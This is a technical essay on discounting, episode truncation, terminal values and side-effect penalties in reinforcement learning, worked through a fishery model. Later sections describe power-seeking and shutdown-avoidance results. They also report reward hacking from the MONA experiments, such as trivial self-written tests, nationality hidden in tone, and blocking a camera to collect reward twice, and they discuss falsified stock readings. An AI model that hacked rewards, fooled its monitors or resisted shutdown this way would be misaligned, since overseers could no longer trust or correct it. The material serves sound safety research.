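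An example is the last yearly step of a fishing episode, with 50 fish in the water and γ = 0.98. The target for selling everything is 50 under both termination and truncation, because an empty sea is worth nothing. If the agent sells 20, the other 30 grow to about 31 over the year. That stock can then supply 1.05 fish a year forever, which is worth about 53. Under termination, the target for selling 20 is only 20, so the agent learns to sell everything. Under truncation, it is 20 + 0.98 × 53, or about 72, so the agent learns to leave the other 30 in the water.

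*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that reports the two kinds of ending separately, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly do. In the paper's example of a racing car, if the race really ends after the last lap, it does not matter that the car is about to crash beyond the finishing line. If the software merely cuts the episode off there, the car should drive as though the race went on, which makes it somewhat slower but keeps it on the track.

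Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) worked out what each case requires in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the task really ends at the time limit, the agent needs to observe how much time is left. In one of their tasks, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for travelling forward. When it could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". The fishing agent's last-day sale is the same behaviour, and it is correct if the task really ends that day.

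If an agent can't observe how much time is left in a task with a fixed end, its training is inconsistent, because the same state is sometimes followed by more reward and sometimes by none. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in one state for all T steps of an episode experiences a 1/T chance of termination at each step. For a fishing agent that holds its stock steady through five yearly steps, this acts like an additional discount rate of roughly 20% a year, four times the growth rate of the fish. So when the software wrongly treats a time limit as termination, the agent can behave as if γ were too low. Lengthening the episode, the usual check, still distinguishes the two problems, because it weakens only the effect of the time limit.

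Short episodes are not a problem in themselves. When an episode's end is only a cut-off, Pardo and colleagues keep the estimated value of what would follow in the learning target, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. With this method, the one-legged robot learned from episodes of a few hundred steps to hop for at least a million. In another task, agents trained in episodes of 50 steps, about long enough to push a cube to one target position. In tests of 1,000 steps, they reached many target positions in a row, far more than agents trained the standard way.

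A developer can also use a rolling horizon with a trained agent. The developer trains the agent on episodes at least as long as the forecast horizon, with a clock that shows the time left in the episode. Once the agent is in use, the developer always sets the clock to the full episode length, so the agent acts every year as it would in the first year of a plan.

### When the estimate at the cut-off is wrong

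Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces the false zero with an estimate, which may also be wrong. Suppose a fishing agent has trained only on five-year episodes that start with 50 fish, and has never taken more than 2 fish a year or seen a stock below 46. If its neural network has learned a value of about 72 for all the stocks it has seen, the network may well give a similar value to an empty sea. At the cut-off, the target for selling everything is then 50 + 0.98 × 72, or about 121, against about 91 for selling 20, so selling everything still looks better. If the agent only ever sells out at the last step, the episode resets before it has to fish an empty sea, and no later data corrects the mistake.

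Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions. When episodes are short, they recommend randomising the starting states, because an agent that always starts in the same state may never reach the others before the episode ends. For the fishery, that means starting episodes at stock levels from 0 to 100, with many near 0. An empty sea is known to have a value of zero, so comparing the network's estimate with zero is a quick check on its predictions.

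Another option is to train without resets, so that the agent has to live with what it has done. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tried this with four standard algorithms on simulated robots, and most did much worse. For one algorithm, soft actor-critic, bringing back occasional random resets raised the final reward, measured from the level of random play, by 150% on a walking robot and by almost 1,400% on a swimming one. Without resets, some agents got stuck in poor states and did not explore enough to escape, while others kept moving into increasingly unusual states. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) examines ways to recover the performance that soft actor-critic loses without resets.

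Wan and colleagues chose tasks in which a robot can always get from one state to another, apart from some transient states. They note that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy without this property, because the agent may enter a bad state and never leave. An empty fishery is such a state, so an agent that empties it in the third year of a single endless run will spend the rest of its training in an empty fishery. Resets are therefore worth keeping for depletable stocks, as long as they do not always restore the same healthy stock.

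Another option is to run the simulation on past the cut-off, so that real rewards replace the estimate. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this when they prepare the value estimates of robot controllers before the main training. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, and the developer accepts an error of τ in the value, an episode of nominal length T has to run until step

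T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln(γ)

For an agent that harvests at most 1.25 fish a year in monthly steps, with an accepted error of 1, this means another 19 years at γ = 0.99 and another 207 years at γ = 0.9983. Simulating 207 years takes under 2,500 steps, which requires almost no compute in a simple simulator but may be infeasible in a detailed model of an aquifer.

### Learning without a discount factor

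A developer who doesn't trust any value of γ can train the agent on its average reward per step over an endless run. This suits a process that never stops and removes the need to set γ, but it amounts to choosing a discount rate of zero. In the fishery, the best average is 1.25 a year, from a stock of 50, whatever discount rate the ministry has chosen.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the long-run average also ignores everything that happens in a finite time. An agent that inherits 20 fish gets the same average whether it rebuilds the stock at once or waits a century. Fossil water is not replenished, so every policy for using it has an average of zero and the criterion cannot rank them.

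Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every discount factor from some point up to 1. Such a policy also has the best average reward, and it still counts early gains. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the level above which every policy that is best under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. They prove that it exists for any problem with finitely many states and actions. In principle, a developer could therefore set γ above this level and use an ordinary algorithm for discounted rewards to get a policy that is also best in the long run.

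This level is hard to find. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a safe γ that needs no assumptions about how the states connect, but that γ is extremely close to 1. For a problem with just three states, in which all probabilities and rewards are multiples of a tenth and no reward exceeds 1, the formula gives a γ that begins with 51 nines after the decimal point, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish from 1. The true level is usually much lower, but it can still be too high to be practical. If the fishery's manager may hold only whole numbers of fish, the 50th fish adds just 0.0005 fish a year to regrowth, so keeping it is worthwhile only at discount rates below 0.05% a year. With monthly steps, that means a γ of about 0.99996 and an effective horizon of 2,000 years. If the stock can take any value, no such level exists, because every positive discount rate puts the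 target slightly below 50.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, so a policy that is best at two values of γ may not be best between or above them. According to *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023), a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when the dynamics are uncertain, as fish growth always is. For stocks, I would start with a yearly discount rate that someone has chosen and can defend, rather than look for the Blackwell discount factor.

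The work on average rewards has nevertheless produced a useful technique, reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. When γ is close to 1, most of the value of any state is a constant that all states share, equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ. For the fishery at γ = 0.9983, where the best policy holds 30 fish and harvests 1.05 a year, this constant is about 53, while one fish more or less changes the value by about 1. A network that mainly learns the constant may miss such small differences between states, and centering removes most of the constant. Wan and colleagues found that centering improved or at least maintained the results of all the algorithms they tested. Performance still fell as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering.

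### What a long horizon costs

A long horizon makes learning noisier, because the agent has to judge each action by the sum of a larger number of random rewards. If the monthly rewards vary independently with variance σ², their discounted sum has variance σ²/(1 − γ²). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9983 multiplies this variance by about six, so the agent needs roughly six times as much data for an equally precise estimate.

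Learning also gets slower. With one-step targets, information about a collapse spreads back through the value estimates one step at a time, and the collapse may come hundreds of monthly steps after its cause. Errors spread back the same way. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a simulated combination lock. The agent had to pick the right one of two actions at each of up to 4,096 positions, and any mistake sent it back to the start. They compared an algorithm that used one-step targets with one that added up 64 steps of actual rewards before using an estimate. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. On harder robot tasks, the standard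 methods still did poorly with a billion recorded steps, while multi-step targets often helped a great deal.

Multi-step targets have a drawback when an agent learns from someone else's behaviour. If the data are the logbooks of a fleet that overfished, 64 steps of actual rewards measure the value of overfishing. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the record only as long as the recorded action looks at least as good as the best of several alternatives, and otherwise uses a one-step target. The method did better than earlier ones on long simulated tasks, but nobody appears to have tried it on a depletable stock.

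If the agent plans with a model of the stock, errors in the model also compound. Suppose the model's growth rate for the fish is 6% when the true rate is 5%. For a stock that starts at 20 fish and is not fished, the forecast is less than 1 fish too high after five years and more than 7 too high after thirty. A planner using this model would also treat a catch of 1.5 fish a year as sustainable, when the true limit is 1.25.

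All this is a reason to train with a lower γ than the one that reflects how much the developer values future reward. The most direct evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who trained agents at γ = 0.99 and at 0.999 and compared their final average reward, a measure that should favour the more patient agent. The higher γ did worse in most cases. On a humanoid robot, it made the gain over random play 42% to 75% smaller, depending on the algorithm, although two algorithms did several times better with it on the swimming robot.

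I doubt that this carries over to slow stocks. A robot that puts a foot wrong falls within a second or two, so 100 steps cover nearly everything that matters. In the fishery, a lower γ changes which policy is best. Discounted at 2% a year, the right policy is worth 72.5 and the sell-off that is optimal at γ = 0.99 is worth 50, a loss of 31%. The lower setting would be better only if poor learning at the correct γ lost more than that. A smaller reduction is easier to defend. At γ = 0.997 the target falls from 30 fish to 14, but the policy is still worth 66, a loss of 9%. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) makes the related point that lowering the discount factor is not feasible in tasks where the only reward comes at a distant goal.

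Lengthening the steps is usually the better way to save effort. With a 2% annual discount rate, an agent that sets its catch once a year needs γ = 0.98, which gives an effective horizon of 50 steps instead of the 600 needed with monthly steps. Little is lost by deciding yearly because the stock barely changes within a year. A low γ is much safer if the agent is also rewarded for the stock it leaves behind, and some researchers prefer short-sighted agents on safety grounds. Both points belong in the discussion of how to value the stock left at the end.

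### Choosing both numbers

1. Take the yearly discount rate from the record of the target. Choose the longest step at which the agent can still react in time, and calculate γ = e^(−δ·dt). Keep at least four decimals for monthly steps and six for daily ones.
2. Compare the effective horizon in years with 1/r, the time scale of the stock. If it is not clearly longer, the settings favour running the stock down, and the accountable person should confirm that this is the intention.
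3. Build a small model of the stock and solve it with a low and a high final level. Lengthen the plan until the first decision is the same in both. For the fishery at 2%, this gives 17 years.
4. Decide whether the process really ends when the episode does. If it does, show the agent the remaining time and use termination. If it does not, use truncation, then pick out the last step of a logged episode and check that its target includes an estimated value.
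5. Choose the episode length. With truncation and varied starting stocks, episodes can be shorter than the plan in step 3. If the value estimates for depleted stocks are poor, run the episodes at least that far past the period in which the agent's decisions matter.
6. Start episodes from the whole range of stock levels, including nearly empty ones. Compare the estimated values at several levels with the rewards that long simulations actually produce.
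7. If learning is too noisy, try longer steps, multi-step targets and reward centering before lowering γ. If γ still has to come down, convert the new value back into a yearly rate, record it beside the official one, and go on judging the agent at the official rate.
8. Retrain with γ slightly higher and slightly lower. In the fishery, monthly values of 0.998 and 0.999 should leave about 26 and 38 fish. If the agent leaves the same number in both cases, something other than the discount factor is deciding how much it takes, and the handling of the last step is the first thing to check.

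## Valuing what is left at the end of the episode

A long horizon makes learning slow and noisy, and the agent will still run down the stock near the end of even a very long episode if it gets no credit for what it leaves. A developer can instead keep the episode short and add a terminal value to the score, which is a credit for the state in which the episode ends. With the right terminal value, the fishing agent makes the same decisions in a five-year episode as it would in the first five years of an endless one. A slightly wrong value may lead it to catch all the fish or stop fishing altogether.

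### The price of the last fish

Suppose the agent has s fish before its last harvest and leaves x of them in the water. If W(x) is the terminal value, the rest of its score is

(s − x) + W(x)

Leaving one more fish costs 1 in lost sales and adds W′(x), the slope of the terminal value. This slope is the shadow price of the stock after the last harvest, meaning the future value gained from one more unit. If W(x) is zero at every stock level, its slope is also zero, so the agent gains nothing by leaving fish and leaves none.

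The agent's decision depends only on the slope of the final value, which is how much that value rises with each extra fish left. A bonus of 1,000 for every final state, full or empty, would raise the score without changing how many fish are left. Pricing leftover fish at zero also affects earlier years if the agent can't sell everything at once. A fleet that can catch at most 10 fish a year would start to clear a stock of 30 a little over three years before the end.

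The simplest credit is a flat amount w for each fish left, which makes the rest of the score s + (w − 1)x. If w is below 1, the agent sells everything. If w is above 1, it sells nothing on the last day and may stop fishing long before. With a 2% discount rate, 50 fish and five years, a credit of 1.05 leads it to sell 13 fish on the first day, never fish again and leave 43. Above about 1.12, it doesn't fish at all and leaves 56. The right number to leave is 30, and a flat credit gets close to that only when w is barely above 1. At 1.001 the agent leaves about 31 fish, but at 0.999 it leaves none.

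### What the next owner could earn

The right terminal value is the continuation value V(x), the most that anyone could still earn from x fish, discounted to the last day of the episode. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the best policy holds the stock at 30, which makes V easy to calculate.

With exactly 30 fish, the next owner harvests F(30) = 0.05 × 30 × 0.7 = 1.05 a year for ever, so V(30) = 1.05/0.02 = 52.5. With more than 30, the next owner sells the surplus at once, so V(50) = 20 + 52.5 = 72.5. With fewer than 30, the next owner has to wait for the stock to grow back, which takes

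t = (1/r) × ln[(30/70) / (x/(100 − x))]

years. From 15 fish the wait is 17.7 years, so V(15) = 52.5 × e^(−0.02 × 17.7) = 36.8. An empty sea never recovers, so V(0) = 0.

The table shows the last-day choice of an agent that still has 50 fish.

| Fish left | Income from the sale | V of the fish left | Total | Value of one more fish in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 1.00 |
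| 30 | 20 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 35 | 36.8 | 71.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 45 | 22.7 | 67.7 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50.0 | rises without limit |

The agent stops selling at 30 fish, because below that each fish is worth more in the water than on the market. Between 30 and 50, the total is the same however many fish the agent keeps, because the next owner could sell the surplus a moment later at the same price. But because of interest, holding all 50 for another year loses about 0.2, so the agent sells 20 fish on the first day of the episode and keeps 30 to the end.

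The five-year score confirms this. The first sale brings in 20, the yearly harvests are worth 5.0 today, and the credit of 52.5, discounted over five years, is worth 47.5. The total is 72.5, the same as V(50) in an endless run. Selling out on the last day would give a total of only 52.1.

The totals change very little near the best choice. Leaving 15 fish instead of 30 loses only 1% of the value, a difference that noise in training could easily hide. If there is another reason to keep the stock at 30, such as a minimum set by biologists, the terminal value alone is unlikely to keep it there.

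### Ways to obtain the value

Few real stocks have a formula for V, but developers can generally estimate it with a form of value iteration. The developer solves the five-year problem with a terminal value of zero, records what each starting stock earns, and uses those earnings as the terminal values in the next round. In the fishery, the first round values 50 fish at 52.1, and each further round removes about a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 32 rounds to come within 1 of the true value of 72.5. The agent makes the right decision much sooner, leaving 30 fish in the second round, because the first round's values have the right slope around 30 fish even though they are far too low.

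With many variables, even one round may need approximation. Jiang and Powell (2014), in *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage*, optimised the bids of a one-megawatt battery in New York. The operator bids an hour ahead, before knowing how much energy the battery will hold, so each bid has to account for the value of the energy left when the hour ends. Their algorithm learns that value faster by using the fact that it never falls as stored energy rises.

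They model the battery's lifespan, a much slower stock, more roughly. A battery lasts about 1,000 to 5,000 charging cycles, or several years, and solving an hourly model over that long would be impractical. Instead, they let the operator set a budget of cycles and count less of the sales revenue as the budget runs out. The operator also chooses how steeply to reduce it, so the price of wear is partly a guess.

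Xu (2020), in *Dynamic Valuation of Battery Lifetime*, calculates that price by working backwards one day at a time. The value of a battery with remaining capacity E on day n is

V_n(E) = max [revenue on day n + γ V_{n+1}(E′)]

where E′ is the capacity left after the day's wear. In Xu's example, a day's trading would earn $200 and reduce the capacity from 90% to 89.5% of the original. The battery could earn $10,000 from the next day on at 90%, but only $9,900 at 89.5%. The wear therefore costs $100, and the trade is worthwhile. The calculation starts from the end of the project, where the battery is worth either nothing or its resale price. If it is worth nothing, wear on the last day costs nothing, and any trade with positive revenue looks worthwhile.

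Many operators instead spread a battery's purchase price over its expected cycles, but the price of a stock can be a poor guide to what it can still earn. In a case study Xu cites, spreading the price this way tripled lifetime revenue compared with ignoring wear, but batteries that cost $300 per kilowatt-hour of capacity still earned only about $200.

Xu also stores the value function compactly, by solving the problem at a few capacity levels and joining the results with straight lines. For the fishery, the values at 0, 15, 30 and 50 fish would be enough. Joining them gives a credit of 2.45 for each of the first 15 fish, 1.05 for each of the next 15 and 1.00 for each of the rest. Xu sets the value of a worn-out battery at zero, and a developer should also set the value of an empty sea at zero.

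Energy planners use purchase costs to remedy the end effects that distort the last years of their models. Wang and Tejada-Arango (2025), in *Discounting Approaches in Multi-Year Investment Modelling for Energy Systems*, spread the cost of a plant over its life as equal yearly payments and credit back the payments that fall after the last modelled year. Their example plant costs €100 per megawatt, lasts eight years and has a 5% cost of capital, which makes the yearly payment €14.74. If the model covers the first five years, the salvage value is the present value of the last three payments, €33.01. With this credit, the net cost of a plant built in the final year is only one year's payment, so the plant no longer looks too expensive. But the credit is the same whether or not anyone will need the plant later, and the formula can't price a stock that nobody bought, such as wild fish or goodwill.

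Requiring the stock to end at or above a set level avoids the need to price what is left. Xu's model requires the battery to end each day with at least as much charge as it had at the start. This suits a stock that fills and empties daily. In the fishery, requiring the initial 50 fish at the end holds back the first sale, although it reduces the value by only 1%. A required level of 30 would give the right result, but someone has to calculate that level first. The rule also gives no guidance if a bad winter puts the required level out of reach.

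### Shaping rewards and the last state

A terminal credit arrives only at the end, which makes it hard to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. In its potential-based form, the designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and the agent receives an extra reward at each step of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

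(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. Φ(s₀) has no effect on the agent's choices because the agent cannot change its starting state, and in an endless run the last term shrinks to zero. But an episode of T steps leaves γ^T Φ(s_T), which is equivalent to a terminal value.

Most designers want shaping only to speed up learning, so they set the potential to zero in every terminal state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which nonzero terminal potentials change the agent's choice. The agent can reach a goal with a reward of 100 or a goal with no reward. If the first goal has a potential of 10 and the second has a potential of 1,000, the shaped agent picks the second.

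The usual convention of setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode still leads the agent to sell off the stock. In the last yearly step of a fishing episode, for example, suppose there are 50 fish in the water and the potential V is 72.5, or 52.5 after selling 20 fish. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, selling everything earns 50 − 72.5 = −22.5 and selling 20 earns 20 − 72.5 = −52.5, so the agent sells everything. If the final potential stays in place, selling everything still earns −22.5, but selling 20 earns more, at 20 + 52.5 − 72.5 = 0.

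A developer who adds shaping to protect a stock should therefore first check the potential at the last step. It should be zero there only if the process really ends and nobody will use what is left. At a cut-off (truncation), setting the potential to zero brings back the sell-off, even if the learning target includes an estimate of later rewards. With shaping, that estimate covers only what the potential leaves out. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a method that deliberately keeps non-zero potentials in terminal states.

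If the developer improves the estimate of V during training, the potential changes too. The cancellation still works as long as each step adds the new potential and subtracts the old one, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

### How agent benchmarks count leftover stock

Current benchmarks for business agents follow no common rule for valuing what is left at the end of an episode. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) compares the conventions of three earlier benchmarks with that of its own simulated electronics factory.

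| Benchmark | What the final score includes |
|---|---|
| OR-Gym (inventory task) | Nothing for leftover stock |
| InventoryBench | Sales margins less holding costs, and nothing for leftover stock |
| Vending-Bench | Net worth, with unsold goods at their wholesale price |
| Factory-simulator | Change in cash, plus unpaid customer bills in full and warehouse stock at a set salvage value |

When a score counts unsold goods at the wholesale price, an agent roughly breaks even by buying an item and leaving it on the shelf. Vending-Bench 2 counts only cash, so an item left unsold on the last day is a pure loss. None of these scores counts customer goodwill. The factory's score also leaves out the condition of its production lines, which wear out, so an agent may gain by skipping repairs in the last weeks.

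One of the factory examples shows how a score can reward finishing with no stock. The factory makes monitors for ten periods and is warned that it will be unable to buy chips in periods 3 to 6. A chip costs 0.5 and has a salvage value of 0.1. Two planning programs each delivered all 40 monitors on time. One finished with an empty warehouse and made a profit of 1,766. The other spent 40 more on materials, recovered 8 of that as salvage value, and made 1,732. The first plan is better if the factory closes after period 10, but if production continues, the leftover material may be worth close to what it cost, which would remove most of the difference.

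The planners also need a value for the stock left at the end of each planning window. Wodecki and colleagues gave different values to two otherwise identical planners. The planner that valued leftover stock at 1.20 times its replacement cost was the one that made 1,732. The planner that used 1.01 delivered only 28 of the 40 monitors and made 1,131. At much lower storage charges, both delivered all 40. In one of those cases with lower charges, reducing the multiplier from 1.01 to 1.00 cut the preferred purchase from 176 chips to 32. The flat credit also caused large changes in behavior when its value changed slightly, but this model was not designed to show that effect.

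### The safety case for short-sighted agents

If giving the remaining stock the right value can replace a long planning horizon, a developer can choose how far ahead the agent plans. Some safety researchers would keep the horizon short, because an agent that plans far ahead has more reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this concern a mathematical form. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

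POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R is the best achievable value under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for merely starting in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. To find out what optimal policies tend to do, the paper takes a reward function and swaps its rewards between states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal in at least as many of these versions as the alternative.

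Turner and colleagues' main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward (γ = 1). Such agents tend to end up wherever more long-run outcomes remain possible. Shutdown leaves only one outcome, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. For γ just below 1, they only conjecture that optimal policies gather resources at the expense of others. A narrower result, that optimal policies tend to keep options open, holds at every γ but requires symmetries that few environments have. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an action that opens up many later options is no more likely to be optimal than one that opens up few.

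Only one outcome remains for an agent once the fish are gone, and the same is true once it is shut down. The foresight that would lead an agent to spare the fish could therefore also lead it to resist being switched off.

The theorems count every version of a reward function equally, whereas developers choose theirs with care. The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and they describe optimal policies, which training rarely produces. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions. Even so, an agent that can only set a yearly catch cannot resist shutdown, so the concern applies to agents that can also spend money, send messages or run code.

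### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents that don't plan ahead on their own but still act with the future in mind. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step the agent maximises only

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps or harms what comes later. Rewards from later steps don't count. In the fishery, r_I would be this year's catch, and r_A the discounted V of next year's stock. An agent with 50 fish would sell 20 and keep 30, as a patient agent would, because V already contains the future.

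MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would reject. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary one, has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

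In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and it scored higher than a model could without using nationality. The MONA model scored at about that limit, and its decisions did not change when the researchers changed the nationality.

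The third setting is closest to a stock with a price. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box, then collects the reward twice. For the approval reward, the researchers used the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, much as V assumes a well-run fishery. The MONA agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without cheating.

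The approval has to come from a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide in the loan task, the agent learned to steer that copy and the hidden signals returned. For a stock, overseers should therefore calculate V from a growth curve they understand. Learning V from the agent's later rewards would turn the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

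The credit also has to come soon after the action if the agent discounts heavily. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, the fishing agent empties the sea if it gets no credit. If it receives a credit of V after five years, it cuts the stock to about 7 fish at the start. It keeps 17 fish if the credit comes after one year and 26 if it comes after one month. A low discount factor is therefore fairly safe if the agent receives the credit at every step, but not if the credit comes only at the end of a long episode.

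### A wrong price or a false reading

An agent that isn't far-sighted can still protect a stock, as long as overseers put the right value on what is left. The table shows what a MONA agent would do in the fishery, starting with 50 fish, if the overseers' values were all too low or too high by the same percentage.

| Error in V | Stock the agent keeps | Value to the owner (best possible: 72.5) |
|---|---|---|
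| 10% too low | 17 | 68.3 |
| 3% too low | 22 | 71.1 |
| None | 30 | 72.5 |
| 3% too high | about 60 | about 52 |
| 10% too high | all of it, for ever | 0 |

Overpricing does more harm here because every fish above 30 is worth almost exactly its market price. Slightly too much credit therefore makes each one seem, every year, worth more in the water than sold. Overseers can avoid this by making the credit drop sharply at the target, for example from 1.2 for each of the first 30 fish to 0.8 for each additional one. The agent then still leaves about 30 fish if the credits are 10% too high or too low. Similarly, the planners in Factory-simulator credit leftover stock only up to the amount they expect to use. Overseers should set both credits as multiples of the current market price, because if fish sold for 1.4, a fixed credit of 1.2 would no longer protect any of them.

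A far-sighted agent depends much less on the price. In a 50-year episode, an agent that discounts at 2% and receives a terminal value 10% too high still keeps the stock at 30 fish for the first 37 years and stops fishing only in the last 13. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent plans over a fixed number of steps and receives the overseer's approval for what follows. This has the same form as a short episode with a terminal value. With more steps, the agent depends less on the overseer's estimate but has more room for plans that nobody foresaw.

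False readings are harder to deal with. If the agent could sell every fish and make the survey still show 30, it would earn 50 from the sale and 52.5 in credit, compared with 72.5 for behaving well. MONA removes the incentive to prepare such a trick over several steps, as with the camera. It doesn't help if the agent can do everything in one step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise steps short enough for overseers to evaluate. With yearly steps, a fishing agent has a whole year to interfere with the survey and sell the fish. Short steps also cause fewer problems under MONA than in ordinary training, because the agent doesn't have to learn from rewards hundreds of steps away. Whatever the step length, someone other than the agent should measure the stock.

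MONA also rules out good strategies that overseers don't recognise as good, and in 2025 its developers considered it unnecessary for the systems of the time. None of their experiments involved a stock that regrows. For an agent that only sets a catch, a long horizon with V as the terminal value is the better choice, since the agent can do little harm by planning ahead and errors in V matter less. For an agent that runs a whole business, with a bank account and an email address, the case for a short horizon is much stronger, and the overseers then need to put far more work into setting the price.

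## Penalties and limits that protect a stock

A terminal value protects only the stocks that someone has thought to assign a value to. AI safety researchers have tried to avoid having to list every stock by penalising an agent for any large effect that its task did not require. Fishery and groundwater managers instead name the stock and forbid people to take it below a certain level. A developer can add either protection to an agent's main reward, but both have trouble with losses that are small in any one year.

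### Penalising lost options

Suppose a robot earns a reward for crossing a room, and its designers forgot to mention the vase in the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise the robot for making states of the world harder to reach. After each step it receives

r − β d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the present state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s falls short of s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

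The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ_r is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. Relative reachability goes through every possible state z, measures how much harder z is to reach from s than from s′, counts any improvement as zero, and takes the average over all |S| states:

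d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines on small grids, where a simple learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes.

| Baseline | Comparison state | Fault that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the beginning | The agent took a diner's sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody could eat it |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase for a reward, then put it back on the belt to break |
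| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | None in these tests |

A third grid had a box in the agent's path. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, failed there with every baseline. Any push was irreversible and drew the maximum penalty, so the agent was penalized no more for pushing the box into the corner than for pushing it elsewhere. Relative reachability passed because its penalty is larger for a box in a corner, which puts many more states out of reach.

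In the fishery, an agent can lower the stock at will but raise it only by waiting. The table shows the penalty d for reducing the stock from 50, measured against a stock still at 50.

| Stock falls to | No discounting (γ_r = 1) | γ_r = 0.98 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0 | about 1 | 0.81 |

Without discounting, the measure detects only extinction, because even a stock of 5 fish will eventually grow back to 50. Discounting gives later recovery less value, so the measure also detects partial losses.

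The stepwise baseline creates different problems. Each year it compares the stock with what it would have been had the agent not fished that year. At γ_r = 0.98, the penalty for taking one fish is about 0.005 when the stock is 50 and 0.027 when it is 5, so it usefully rises as fish become scarce. But an agent that takes 1.25 fish a year from a stock of 50 is penalized every year, although the stock never falls. And once the stock is down to 5, the comparison starts from 5, so the penalty no longer reflects the 45 missing fish.

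With the inaction baseline, old losses still count. However, an unfished stock would grow from 50 to 73 in twenty years and to 92 in fifty, so an agent that holds the stock at 50 falls further below the baseline every year.

Both versions are worse for stocks that need upkeep. If a water company does nothing, its pipes decay, so the baseline includes that decay and an agent gets no penalty for neglecting them. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road always crashes if the agent does nothing, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. For such stocks, developers should define the baseline as normal maintenance instead of inaction.

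### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

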